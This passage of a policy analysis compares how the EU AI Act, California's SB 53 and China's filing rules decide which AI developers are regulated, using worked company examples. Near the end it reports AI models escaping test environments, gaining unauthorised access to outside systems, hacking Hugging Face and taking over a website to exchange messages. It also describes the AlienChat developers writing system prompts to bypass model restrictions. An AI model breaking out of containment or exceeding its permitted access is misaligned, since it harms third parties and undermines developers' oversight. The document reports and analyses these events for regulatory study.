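If a company increases its research compute tenfold while its human and AI labour stays the same, progress becomes 10^0.45, or about 2.8, times as fast. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours rules that restrict research compute. The exponents are assumptions, but he thinks his main result does not depend on this particular equation. A trigger based on a company's total compute would fit this account better than one based on its largest run, and would resemble Ball and Ramakrishnan's alternative of counting only spending on compute.

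Spending is also hard to measure. If a company buys $4 billion of chips and uses them for four years, its spending could be counted as $4 billion in the first year or $1 billion in each year. The sample wording doesn't settle this, or how to value computing power that a partner supplies at a discount. Compute, by contrast, has a physical unit, and a cloud company that rents out chips has its own record of their use. SB 1047 would have put duties on these cloud companies as well as on developers, according to CSIS. SB 53 covers only developers, which makes their figures harder to check.

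### Split companies, small developers and open weights

A company could try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing its research among several companies, each spending $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law has long dealt with this kind of evasion. Courts can "pierce the veil" between a company and its owners, and banking regulators ask whether several firms are under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect evasion to be easy to spot because so few companies work at the frontier. Their reply is convincing, but their sample wording refers only to "an individual or entity", so a real statute would need something like SB 53's rule that includes affiliates.

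It is harder to answer the objection that a company spending far less might build something dangerous. The triggers give quite different results here, assuming that each company supplies its model in the EU:

| Company | SB 53 (10^26) | AI Act (10^25) | Spending ($1 billion a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends $5 billion a year; largest model ever took 8 × 10^25 | Not covered | Systemic-risk duties | Covered |
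| Spends $5 billion a year; once trained a 2 × 10^26 model; newest took 8 × 10^25 | Company covered, newest model mostly not | Systemic-risk duties | Covered |
| Spends $300 million a year; newest model took 1.2 × 10^26 | Covered, with the heaviest duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Systemic-risk duties | Not covered |
| Spends $50,000 to remove the safeguards from another company's open-weight model | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |

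Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, and that rules for the largest companies would then not be enough. They argue that such rules would still be necessary because the most advanced developers would encounter new dangers first, such as models that deceive the people training them. For everyone else, they write, "we do not have any very good answer". If only a few smaller firms were involved, lawmakers could write a second set of company rules for them. Restrictions on who may possess or use powerful models might become necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are most confident in recommending heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with frontier models.

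Open weights make that spread much faster. A spending trigger would cover a large developer's decision to release its weights, and the law could require the developer to consider beforehand how people might alter them. But anyone could then alter a copy for so little money that the trigger would not apply. The Commission's one-third rule also misses such alterations, so replacing compute with spending would not solve this problem.

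### Triggers based on what a model can do

Lawmakers could avoid proxies by regulating models with specified dangerous capabilities, as the Center for Data Innovation has urged Congress to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if finding such a capability brought developers under the law, they would have a reason not to look for it, or not to publish what they found. The public currently depends on developers for most of what it knows about these risks. Another problem is that dangerous tendencies may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still consider covering a developer whose model *clearly* showed certain highly dangerous capabilities, if lawmakers drafted the provision cautiously.

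Pretraining loss might seem a good compromise. It measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. Developers can measure it before they begin reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor their models. He meant these as voluntary commitments, but a legislature could use the same measure as a trigger for regulation.

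A law that applied only to models with a loss below 0.89 would have covered OpenAI's GPT-4.5 but not its stronger model, o3. In Kaplan's data, as 机器之心 reports, GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and o3 had a loss of 0.902. But o3 scored higher on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, 149 to 137, because reinforcement learning had made it much stronger.

Loss is also easy to manipulate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still think a limit on loss would be useful alongside other measures. Kaplan prefers to add tests of the finished model, partly because customers pay for ability rather than low loss. To score badly on a broad capability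 index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

Giving outsiders a right to test models would weaken developers' incentive to avoid testing, since a developer could no longer stay outside a capability-based law simply by running no tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who could test models before release. California has enacted SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, according to the Governor of California. A capability-based law would still have to determine, before any test results exist, which companies must admit evaluators. It could use compute or spending to do so, even if neither is a good measure of danger.

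## China's rules: filed algorithms and the services that use them

China requires companies to file an algorithm with the state if the service using it could sway public opinion or mobilise people, regardless of training compute, revenue or research spending. A start-up with a small public chat app may therefore have to file, while a company that trains a very large model but never offers it to the public does not.

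Three regulations use this approach. The first, in force since March 2022, covers recommendation algorithms, which choose what a user sees in a news feed, search results or an online shop. The second, in force since January 2023, covers "deep synthesis", meaning content that AI has generated or altered. The third, a set of interim measures from August 2023, covers generative AI services for the public.

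### Why regulators began with recommendation algorithms

Recommendation algorithms were an odd choice for China's first AI regulation, since most people debating AI rules abroad thought such algorithms fairly harmless. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) attributes the choice to the rise of Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm selected stories for readers, threatening the Chinese Communist Party's ability to set a single narrative and decide which stories reached the public. Officials wanted to control how algorithms spread content, and the regulation they wrote never mentions "artificial intelligence".

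The deep synthesis rules began with a similar worry about deepfakes, after face-swap videos caught the public's attention. Chinese technology companies persuaded regulators to adopt the blander term "deep synthesis", and the final rules also cover written text, music and virtual scenes.

In 2020 a widely read magazine article described how delivery companies' algorithms exploited and endangered their riders, and within a year the draft rules on recommendation algorithms also included protections for workers. Sheehan uses such episodes to argue that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and companies shaped these regulations more than China's top leaders did.

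China probably chose to regulate services because its officials were originally concerned with what people read. The service shows people that content, whoever trained the model behind it.

### The trigger in the three rules

Each regulation covers more services than have to file:

| Regulation | Services covered | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms (2022) | Online services that use algorithms to generate, recommend, rank, filter or dispatch | Service providers |
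| Deep synthesis (2023) | Online services that use AI to generate or alter text, sound, images or virtual scenes | Mainly service providers and their technical supporters |
| Generative AI (2023) | Services that generate content for the public in mainland China | Service providers, including those that offer a model through a programming interface |

Every provider of a recommendation service must let users switch off personalised recommendations, but providers must file their algorithms only if their services have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". This wording is from AGORA's translation of Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), and the two earlier regulations use nearly the same phrase. Providers of these services must also carry out a security assessment.

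None of the three regulations defines the phrase. Earlier provisions, from 2018, give examples that include forums, chat groups, short-video apps and live streaming, and add any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise people to act. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time doesn't obviously belong on that list, but in practice regulators include it, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Chinese lawyers interviewed by Bit Wise between April and June 2024 indicated that the condition generally covered all generative AI products open to the public. Some people in the industry thought it could also cover products meant only for businesses.

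The test for whether a generative AI service must file has therefore become roughly whether it is "available to the public". That is easy to apply to a popular chatbot, but it leaves the maker of a more specialized tool, such as one for hospital staff, unsure whether to file.

Under Article 23 of the 2022 regulation, regulators grade providers partly by their number of users (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). They also consider the kind of content, the importance of the data and how far the service interferes in users' activities. The grade affects how regulators manage a provider, but having few users does not exempt a service from filing.

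The trigger depends on the service, but some duties cover work done long before launch. Article 7 of the interim measures requires providers to use training data and foundation models from lawful sources and to improve the quality of their data. A company planning a public chatbot can expect these duties while it is still choosing its data. If it doesn't plan a launch, none of the three regulations requires it to report the training run, so the regulator may not learn of a powerful model until someone wants to offer it to the public.

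### Filing an algorithm

A company files through an online system run by the Cyberspace Administration. Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, a guide by a Chinese law firm, divides the procedure into three steps:

1. **The company.** The applicant identifies itself and describes the department responsible for algorithm security. It also describes its policies for monitoring the algorithm, punishing violations, handling emergencies and reviewing ethics. An official must approve this information before the company can continue.
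2. **The algorithm.** The company submits a self-assessment report on the algorithm's workflow, data, model, use and risks, and on the measures it takes to control those risks. A service provider must add how it moderates content, labels generated material, corrects rumours and protects users' rights. The company also drafts a public description of the algorithm's principles, purpose and uses, from which it can leave out trade secrets.
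3. **The product.** A service provider lists the products that use the algorithm and what they do. A company that only supplies technology to others describes its plan for technical support.

Once the file is complete, the Cyberspace Administration has 30 working days to accept it, issue a number and publish the filing. Zhong Lun says the process can take more than two months because officials may ask for revisions. The company must then display the number on its website or app, with a link to the published information.

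The regulations are less clear about when to file. Under the 2022 text, a company has 10 working days after it starts providing the service. The interim measures refer to the same procedure, but Zhong Lun takes them to require filing before launch. In practice, apps need to file by the earlier date because Article 13 of the deep synthesis regulation requires app stores to check a service's filing and security assessment, and to refuse or remove apps that break the rules. App stores therefore have their own duties, even though they neither built the model nor run the service.

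A company must update its filing within 10 working days of any change in the filed information, and cancel it within 20 working days of closing the service. The regulation sets no minimum size for a change. A company that replaces the model beneath its app presumably has to update the filing, even if it trained nothing itself, because the self-assessment report describes the model. Whether a new system prompt requires an update is less clear, and depends largely on how closely the original report described the old one.

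Article 20 of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), as reproduced in AGORA, requires a deep synthesis provider to carry out a security assessment when it launches a new product, use or function with public opinion properties. The same model can therefore need another assessment if its provider puts it to a new use of this kind.

A company that fails to file a recommendation algorithm first receives a warning and an order to correct the failure. If it refuses, or if the circumstances are serious, the authorities can suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). Regulators can also cancel a filing that a company obtained with false information. For most companies, removal from the app stores would cost far more than the fine.

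### Service providers, technical supporters and Baidu's two filings

The deep synthesis regulation divides responsibility between service providers, which offer deep synthesis services, and technical supporters, which supply technology to those providers. Article 23 defines each in one line and doesn't specify how much help makes a company a technical supporter.

Under Article 19, service providers must file using the 2022 procedure, and technical supporters must follow the same steps by reference. This is clearer in the translation in CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, than in AGORA's version. The sentence on technical supporters doesn't repeat the condition about public opinion, but *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, applies the condition to both groups.

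Their other duties overlap only partly. Both must manage training data, check their algorithms regularly and assess the security of tools that edit faces or voices. Only the service provider must verify users' identities, review what they type and what the system generates, label the output and handle complaints.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, has filed its ERNIE model both as a service provider and as a technical supporter, Bit Wise reports. The first filing covers the ERNIE app and website, which anyone can use, and the second covers products that Baidu sells to businesses. One model can therefore appear in the registry several times, so the number of filings can exceed the number of models.

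According to Zhong Lun, a company that buys deep synthesis technology and uses it to serve the public must file as a service provider, even if its supplier, such as Baidu, has already filed. If the pharmacy chain from the earlier example operated in China, it would probably be the service provider, because it offers the chatbot to customers. The model's developer, the fine-tuner and the app builder could all be technical supporters. If the app builder also offered the chatbot to the public on its own website, it would also have to file as a service provider.

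The AI Act would normally treat the pharmacy chain as only a deployer, but the Chinese rules make it a service provider as soon as it offers the service to the public, even if it hasn't modified the AI system.

### Filing and registration for generative AI

Under Article 17 of the interim measures, generative AI companies go through the existing security assessment and algorithm filing. The Cyberspace Administration has also created a second, much tougher procedure, which it calls the filing of a "generative AI service" in its notices. Bit Wise found that the interim measures don't describe this procedure, and one lawyer explained that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

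A company typically completes the ordinary algorithm filing, which is largely a formality, and then moves on to the generative AI filing if its product is open to the public. It submits, among other documents:

- a security self-assessment;
- its service agreement with users;
- the rules its workers follow when they label training data;
- a list of keywords that the service blocks;
- a set of test questions.

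The company also creates accounts through which provincial officials can test the model before launch. If the officials dislike the answers, the company fine-tunes the model and tries again, sometimes several times. Everyone in the industry whom Bit Wise consulted expected the tests to focus on politically or legally unacceptable content. They disagreed about other matters, including whether provincial offices run the tests or only forward documents to Beijing. Procedures may also have changed since 2024.

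Scholars have disagreed about whether to call this a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a scholar of Chinese law, cited lawyers who observed that many AI companies merely register their security assessments with local offices. Sheehan thought regulators were treating registration more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. For public chatbots, Sheehan's description seems closer to the evidence. Companies don't formally fail, but they can't launch while they still have to adjust their models. The trigger is still the launch of a service, but officials spend much of their effort examining the model.

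If an app directly calls another company's filed model, through a programming interface or otherwise, the local cyberspace office *registers* the app, and its owner doesn't have to file the model again. 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration's notice of 20 November 2026, sets out this arrangement. It also requires an app that is already online to show which filed or registered service it uses, giving the model's name and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

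Article 9 of the interim measures makes a provider responsible as the "producer" of the content its service generates, and registration does not shift that responsibility to the model's developer. Article 22 defines a provider as anyone who uses generative AI technology to offer such a service, including through a programming interface. The company that sells access to a model and the company that builds a public app on it can therefore both be providers.

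The official counts show how quickly the second group is growing:

| Date | Filed generative AI services | Registered apps and functions |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first row comes from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), the second from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, and the third from the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办). In 2025 regulators accepted 446 filings and 330 registrations. In the first ten months of 2026 they accepted 497 filings and 520 registrations, so newly registered apps built on filed models now outnumber newly filed services. The authorities publish only successful applications, so the totals leave out companies that tried and gave up.

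### When a company modifies the model

The word "directly" in the registration rule matters to a company that changes someone else's model. If the pharmacy's app builder calls a filed model, adds a system prompt and connects the leaflet database, it still calls the model directly, so local registration seems enough. A full filing looks more likely if a fine-tuner downloads an open-weight model, trains it on pharmacists' answers and runs the altered copy on its own servers for the public, because officials have not tested the altered model.

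That is an inference from the notice's wording, and the three regulations contain no equivalent of the European Commission's one-third rule to settle it. The question is whether the service still uses the filed model, regardless of how long the training run was. The approach could catch a brief fine-tuning run that removes a model's refusals, but it could also burden a company whose fine-tuning changed little more than the chatbot's tone.

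Someone who uploads altered weights but offers no service is harder to classify under these rules. The interim measures cover those who provide a generative AI service to the public, and a file of weights generates nothing until somebody runs it. If a public service later used the file, a regulator might call the uploader a technical supporter, but the uploader may not know that the service exists.

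The lighter route for apps also has a weakness, because officials test a filed model with its developer's settings, and a different system prompt can make the same model behave very differently. Prompts of this kind were central to a Shanghai criminal case.

### The AlienChat case

AlienChat was an app that let users talk to AI companions. Its developers connected it to foreign language models and launched it in June 2023. It attracted about 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom paid, and took in more than 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000) in membership fees, according to 扬子晚报's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026). Police arrested two of the people behind it in April 2024 after a user complained, and the service closed.

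Investigators examined 12,495 chats from 150 randomly chosen paying users and classified 3,618 of them, or 29%, as obscene. Those chats involved 141 of the 150 users. In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court convicted both defendants of producing obscene materials for profit, and sentenced one defendant to four years in prison and the other to a year and a half.

South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reports that Zhou Xiaoyang, a lawyer for one defendant, blamed the foreign models available at the time, which he said were prone to sexual answers. He argued that his client had edited the system prompt to make the characters more intelligent and emotionally responsive, that the chats were private, and that users had steered them. He thought it was asking a lot of a start-up to answer for a base model it had not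 developed.

The court found that the defendants had written and revised system prompts to get past the model's restrictions, and that the wording of the prompts showed their intent. Zhang (2026) adds in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* that the app's review mechanism checked only the characters' backgrounds, with no real review of what users typed or what the model answered. The court treated this as a violation of the interim measures. It also cited those measures for the principle that a provider bears a producer's responsibility for generated content.

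Much of the argument on appeal concerned causation. Zhou asked for experiments on whether the same prompts would necessarily lead to obscene answers. If the foreign models had given similar answers without the defendants' prompts, the claim that the prompts had broken through the models' restrictions would have been much weaker. But a permissive model and a prompt that encourages it can both contribute to the same answer, so evidence against the model would not automatically have cleared the developers.

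The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court held hearings in January and May 2026 and ruled on 3 December. It upheld the sentences but changed the offence to producing *and disseminating* obscene materials for profit, according to a defendant's family cited in 刘 (2026), *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*.

Police detained one defendant on suspicion of producing obscene materials, but prosecutors charged dissemination, and the trial court then convicted both defendants of production. A conviction for production treats the developers as the makers of text that a model wrote in reply to a user, whereas someone who disseminates material may only be passing on what another person made. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, disputed treating developers as the makers, arguing that they provide a tool and at most help users to generate the material. The addition of dissemination on appeal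 is surprising, because the trial court had accepted that private chats lacked the features of dissemination. Early reports of the appeal did not include the court's reasons for adding it.

A second court has since taken a similar view of production. It convicted the developers of another sexual chatbot because users could act only within a framework the developers had built and controlled, according to 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026).

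### What the judgment can show about filing

AlienChat's developers were sentenced to prison for making and spreading obscene material for money, not for failing to carry out a security assessment or register the app. Companies that have filed can commit the same offence. A company that launched a harmless chatbot without filing would face warnings, orders to correct the problem and perhaps suspension.

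The case shows that Chinese courts can use the interim measures as a standard for judging a developer's conduct, even in a criminal trial. Prosecutors can argue from a provider's failure to review its model's answers, whatever penalties the measures themselves set. The case also suggests that building on another company's model is a weak defence for a developer who wrote prompts to bypass that model's safeguards.

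The AlienChat case leaves open what happens to a developer who writes an ordinary prompt and gets obscene answers from a badly made model. The courts did not need to decide whether the foreign companies that trained the models bore any responsibility, because those companies were not on trial. The case also did not test whether the Cyberspace Administration would have accepted a filing. AlienChat could not have used today's easier route, local registration, unless its foreign models had been filed in China, because that route is for apps that call filed models.

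The dates also complicate the comparison. The interim measures took effect on 15 August 2023, two months after the app launched, so they applied for most of its life but not at the beginning. The deep synthesis regulation, which has its own filing and content review duties, already applied at launch.

### Companion services and models on phones

An app like AlienChat would now probably fall into a separate category, human-like interactive AI services. New measures on these services took effect in July 2026, according to the July issue of *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事务所. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes them as AI companion and emotional interaction services. The category depends on the relationship a service offers users, so the same model could power a companion app inside the category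 and a tax adviser outside it. The Cyberspace Administration has begun to identify such services in its notices, and one of the 133 generative AI services filed in September and October 2026 was human-like.

Regulators have also extended filing to generative AI that runs on a phone instead of a remote server. Seven such services had completed filing by July, and three more followed in September and October. In November, Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, completed a filing that added tablets and laptops, according to a headline in 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Extending an existing service to new kinds of device apparently required another filing.

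The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, changed less about who must file. The law's article on AI mainly gives tasks to the state, such as supporting research and monitoring risks, though the January issue of 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026) calls the law a foundation for AI governance. The law matters to providers chiefly because the interim measures rely on it for many of their penalties.

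A general AI law could change the unit of regulation more deeply, for instance by putting duties on companies that train powerful models but never offer them to the public. In July 2026 China's main economic planning agency promised to speed up work on such a law. Until one passes, regulators are using their existing powers over services. In the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI, they took action against more than 14,000 AI products, over six times the combined number of filed services and registered apps in the October count.

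## The same events under all three laws

Companies working on the same AI product can have many obligations under one of these laws and none under another. Two cases show where the differences arise. In the first, which is invented, a model passes through four companies. In the second, which is real, models got into other organisations' computers while their developers were testing them. In both cases, an answer is "settled" if the enacted text gives it, and an "interpretation" if it depends on guidance, regulators' practice or a disputed reading.

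### Four companies and one model

- **Company A** trains a language model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and releases the weights under an open licence.
- **Company B**, which has annual revenue of $700 million, trains A's model further with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and sells access to the result under its own name.
- **Company C** writes a system prompt for B's model and offers the public a general chatbot.
- **Company D** uses C's chatbot to screen job applicants.

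We assume that A and B are unrelated, that neither has trained a larger model, and that all four do business in the EU, California and mainland China.

Training A's model took eight times the compute at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. A must therefore notify the Commission, evaluate the model, manage its risks and report serious incidents, even though the model has an open licence. A has no duties under California's SB 53, because the model's training compute is 20% below that law's threshold of 10^26 operations. Both conclusions are settled, although A can still argue to the Commission that the model is less capable than the AI Act presumes. China's rules cover services, and A has only published weights, so it probably has nothing to file there unless it also runs a public chatbot. The conclusion about China is an interpretation, because a regulator could call A a technical supporter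 of the services that use its model.

B used 37.5% as much compute as A, which exceeds the Commission's one-third threshold, so B becomes the provider of a modified model. Because A's model has systemic risk, B must also evaluate the modified model and manage its risks. If A kept its compute secret, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and B used nine times that. This conclusion is an interpretation, because the one-third rule comes from non-binding guidelines.

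SB 53 is harder to apply to B. The two training runs add up to 1.1 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold of 10^26. If A's compute counts towards B's total, B is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one that must publish a framework. If only B's own compute counts, B is far below the threshold and has no duties under the law. The second reading fits the statute's wording better, but under it neither company is a *frontier developer*, because neither used more than 10^26 operations itself. The finished model may well still be a *frontier model*, since the definition of that term adds later training to the original run. But SB 53's duties fall on developers, so nobody would have to publish a report on the model or tell the state if it caused a disaster.

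In China, B's legal status depends on its customers. If it sells access only to businesses such as C, it is probably a technical supporter, though a company that supplies a model through a programming interface can also count as a provider under the interim measures. B has a commercial reason to file its model either way, because C can use the lighter registration procedure only if B has done so.

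C has done no training, so under the Commission's rule it doesn't become a model provider. It is the provider of an AI system, and must make sure that people know they are talking to a machine. The AI Office enforces these transparency rules when one company offers both the system and the underlying model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. C built on B's model, so a national authority would normally be responsible, though the AI Office would be if B had launched the same chatbot.

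SB 53 puts no duty on C, even if the chatbot has fifty million users. In China, the duties fall mainly on C. Under the text of the rules, C is clearly the provider of a generative AI service and is responsible for what the service generates. C's duty to file depends partly on regulators' practice of applying the filing requirement to public chatbots.

D's position in the EU depends on what C said about its chatbot. If C sold it as a general assistant and clearly excluded hiring, D gives the system a high-risk purpose by using it to rank applicants, and so becomes its provider. If C advertised it for recruitment, C was already the provider of a high-risk system and D is only a deployer. Under the Act's text, a change of purpose can make D a provider, but the effect of C's advertising rests on draft guidelines. In either case, the high-risk duties begin only on 2 December 2027.

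If D were a public body and remained a deployer, it would also have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027.

SB 53 does not cover D. China's interim measures probably don't either, because Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. China's rules on recommendation algorithms could apply if D ran a public job site that ranked candidates for other employers, since they cover online services that rank and filter.

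### Changing the size of B's training run

Everything above stays the same in this table except the amount of training that B adds to A's model:

| B's added training (FLOP) | Model provider in the EU? | Frontier developer, counting A's compute? | Frontier developer, counting only B's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10^25 | No (19% of A's compute) | No (total 9.5 × 10^25) | No |
| 2.5 × 10^25 | No (31%) | Yes (total 1.05 × 10^26) | No |
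| 3 × 10^25 | Yes (37.5%) | Yes (total 1.1 × 10^26) | No |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes (150%) | Yes (total 2 × 10^26) | Yes |

The results change as B's compute increases. Above 2 × 10^25 operations, the total passes California's threshold. Above about 2.7 × 10^25, B passes the Commission's one-third threshold. Above 10^26, B is a frontier developer on either reading of SB 53.

The second row is surprising because the EU has the lower compute threshold and usually covers more companies. With 2.5 × 10^25 operations of its own, B could be a large frontier developer in California while having no model duties in Europe under the Commission's indicator. Which mark B reaches first depends on the size of A's model. If A used X operations, B reaches the EU's mark at X/3 and California's cumulative mark at 10^26 − X. B therefore reaches the EU's mark first if X is below 7.5 × 10^25, and California's first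 if X is above it, as it is here.

Measurement errors can also change the results. The Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30%. Suppose A estimated 8 × 10^25 but actually used 1.04 × 10^26. A would then be a frontier developer in California without knowing it. B's share would fall to 29%, so B would not be a provider under the Commission's indicator, although it would think it was.

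B's revenue matters only in California, and only if A's compute counts. If B's revenue were $400 million instead of $700 million, B would still have to publish a basic model report and report incidents, but it wouldn't need a framework or face a civil penalty.

In China, C's choice of customers could change the result, but none of these numbers affects it. If C closed the chatbot to the public and sold it only to companies, the case for filing would be much weaker.

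With the original numbers, the results are:

| Company | EU AI Act | SB 53 | China's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: trains the model | Systemic-risk duties. **Settled**, but A can contest the presumption | None. **Settled** | Probably none without a public service. **Interpretation** |
| B: trains it further | Provider of the modified model. **Interpretation** | Large frontier developer if A's compute counts, otherwise no duties. **Interpretation** | Technical supporter or provider. **Interpretation** |
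| C: writes a prompt and runs the chatbot | Provider of a system. **Settled**. Not of a model. **Interpretation** | None. **Settled** | Service provider. **Settled**. Must file or register. **Interpretation**, based on practice |
| D: screens applicants | From December 2027, provider or deployer of a high-risk system. **Interpretation** | None. **Settled** | Probably none. **Interpretation** |

### Models that got out during tests

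The four companies all released or used something that others could see. But developers keep many of the most capable models in-house for months before anyone else can use them, and they never release some of them.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by an external partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic ran the tests without the cyber safeguards it adds to released models, as is standard for such evaluations. It judged the models' behaviour reckless and their reasoning biased towards treating real systems as simulated, but found no attempt to conceal evidence.

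The models were at different stages, which affects how the laws apply. Two were the production models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, one was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and one was an internal research model. Anthropic regularly runs these tests before it releases a model.

OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident in July, when its agents escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. Regulators have said more in public about OpenAI's incident than about Anthropic's, but both incidents raise the same legal problem.

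### Whether the AI Act reaches internal use and testing

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models generally begin when a company places a model on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in SpringLex's *Preamble Recitals*, excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before then.

Under the EU AI Act, a company can place a model on the market without selling it to anyone. The European Commission says in its published answers that this includes using a model in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A bank that trained a general-purpose model and used it only to decide on loans would therefore have a provider's duties. An unreleased model that a developer uses to write code for its commercial chatbot is harder to classify, but it may already count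 as being on the market if that work is essential to the chatbot.

Recital 97 exempts a company's own model when the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. But it also says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Read broadly, that sentence denies these models the exemption for internal use. However, the recital also excludes models that a company uses solely for research and development before release, and a recital cannot create a duty that the Act's articles don't contain.

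A lawyer and a Commission official disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers a test that goes wrong. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". The official, who was anonymous, said that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both statements and says that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

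The comparison explains why the Commission wants to act, but not which words in the Act allow it to. Placing a model on the market means *supplying* it in the course of a commercial activity. A model that breaks into a European company's servers has affected the market, but nobody has supplied it there.

The Commission has a better argument when the model later goes on sale. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release or use, and the Commission treats everything from the start of pre-training as one lifecycle. Once a company releases a model, the Commission can therefore ask what went wrong in the tests and what the company did about it. This argument applies well to Anthropic's production models but gives the Commission little basis to act on a research model that never goes on sale. The Next Web reports that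 OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face breach mainly on a model of that kind.

### Which incidents the EU wants to hear about

Even for a model on the market, the duty to report depends on how serious the incident was. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", a phrase that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes from the text. DLA Piper (2025) sets out the definition of a serious incident. The malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

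- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A break-in at a software company doesn't obviously meet the first two conditions. It could meet the third if it exposed personal data, since EU data protection law protects a fundamental right. One of Anthropic's incidents involved user data. Whether that is enough is open to interpretation, and DLA Piper notes that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined.

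The code of practice for general-purpose models is more specific, giving signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. That article concerns a separate case, in which OpenAI's agents took over a disused website and exchanged messages there for two months. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission, but neither has said which obligation it was meant to satisfy. Neither the Act nor the code appears to set a deadline for reporting unintended model behavior that causes no measurable damage.

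Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that it may not require companies to report future incidents. Scannell's view of testing suggests that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face incident, and no court has ruled on the question.

### The Commission's response

Anthropic and OpenAI both told the Commission about their incidents before the incidents became public, officials said at a briefing that Foo (2026) reported on 31 July. The AI Office later found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report that *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises. The topics of the requests include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

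In November the Commission asked for more information. Uuk reports that it wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month.

Requests and investigations do not establish a violation, and the Commission can ask many of these questions without settling the dispute about testing, because both companies also have models on the EU market. The dispute would matter much more if the Commission tried to fine a company for the escape itself. Timing could also be a problem, because all four of Anthropic's incidents happened before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, though the duties already applied.

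### SB 53's summaries of internal risk

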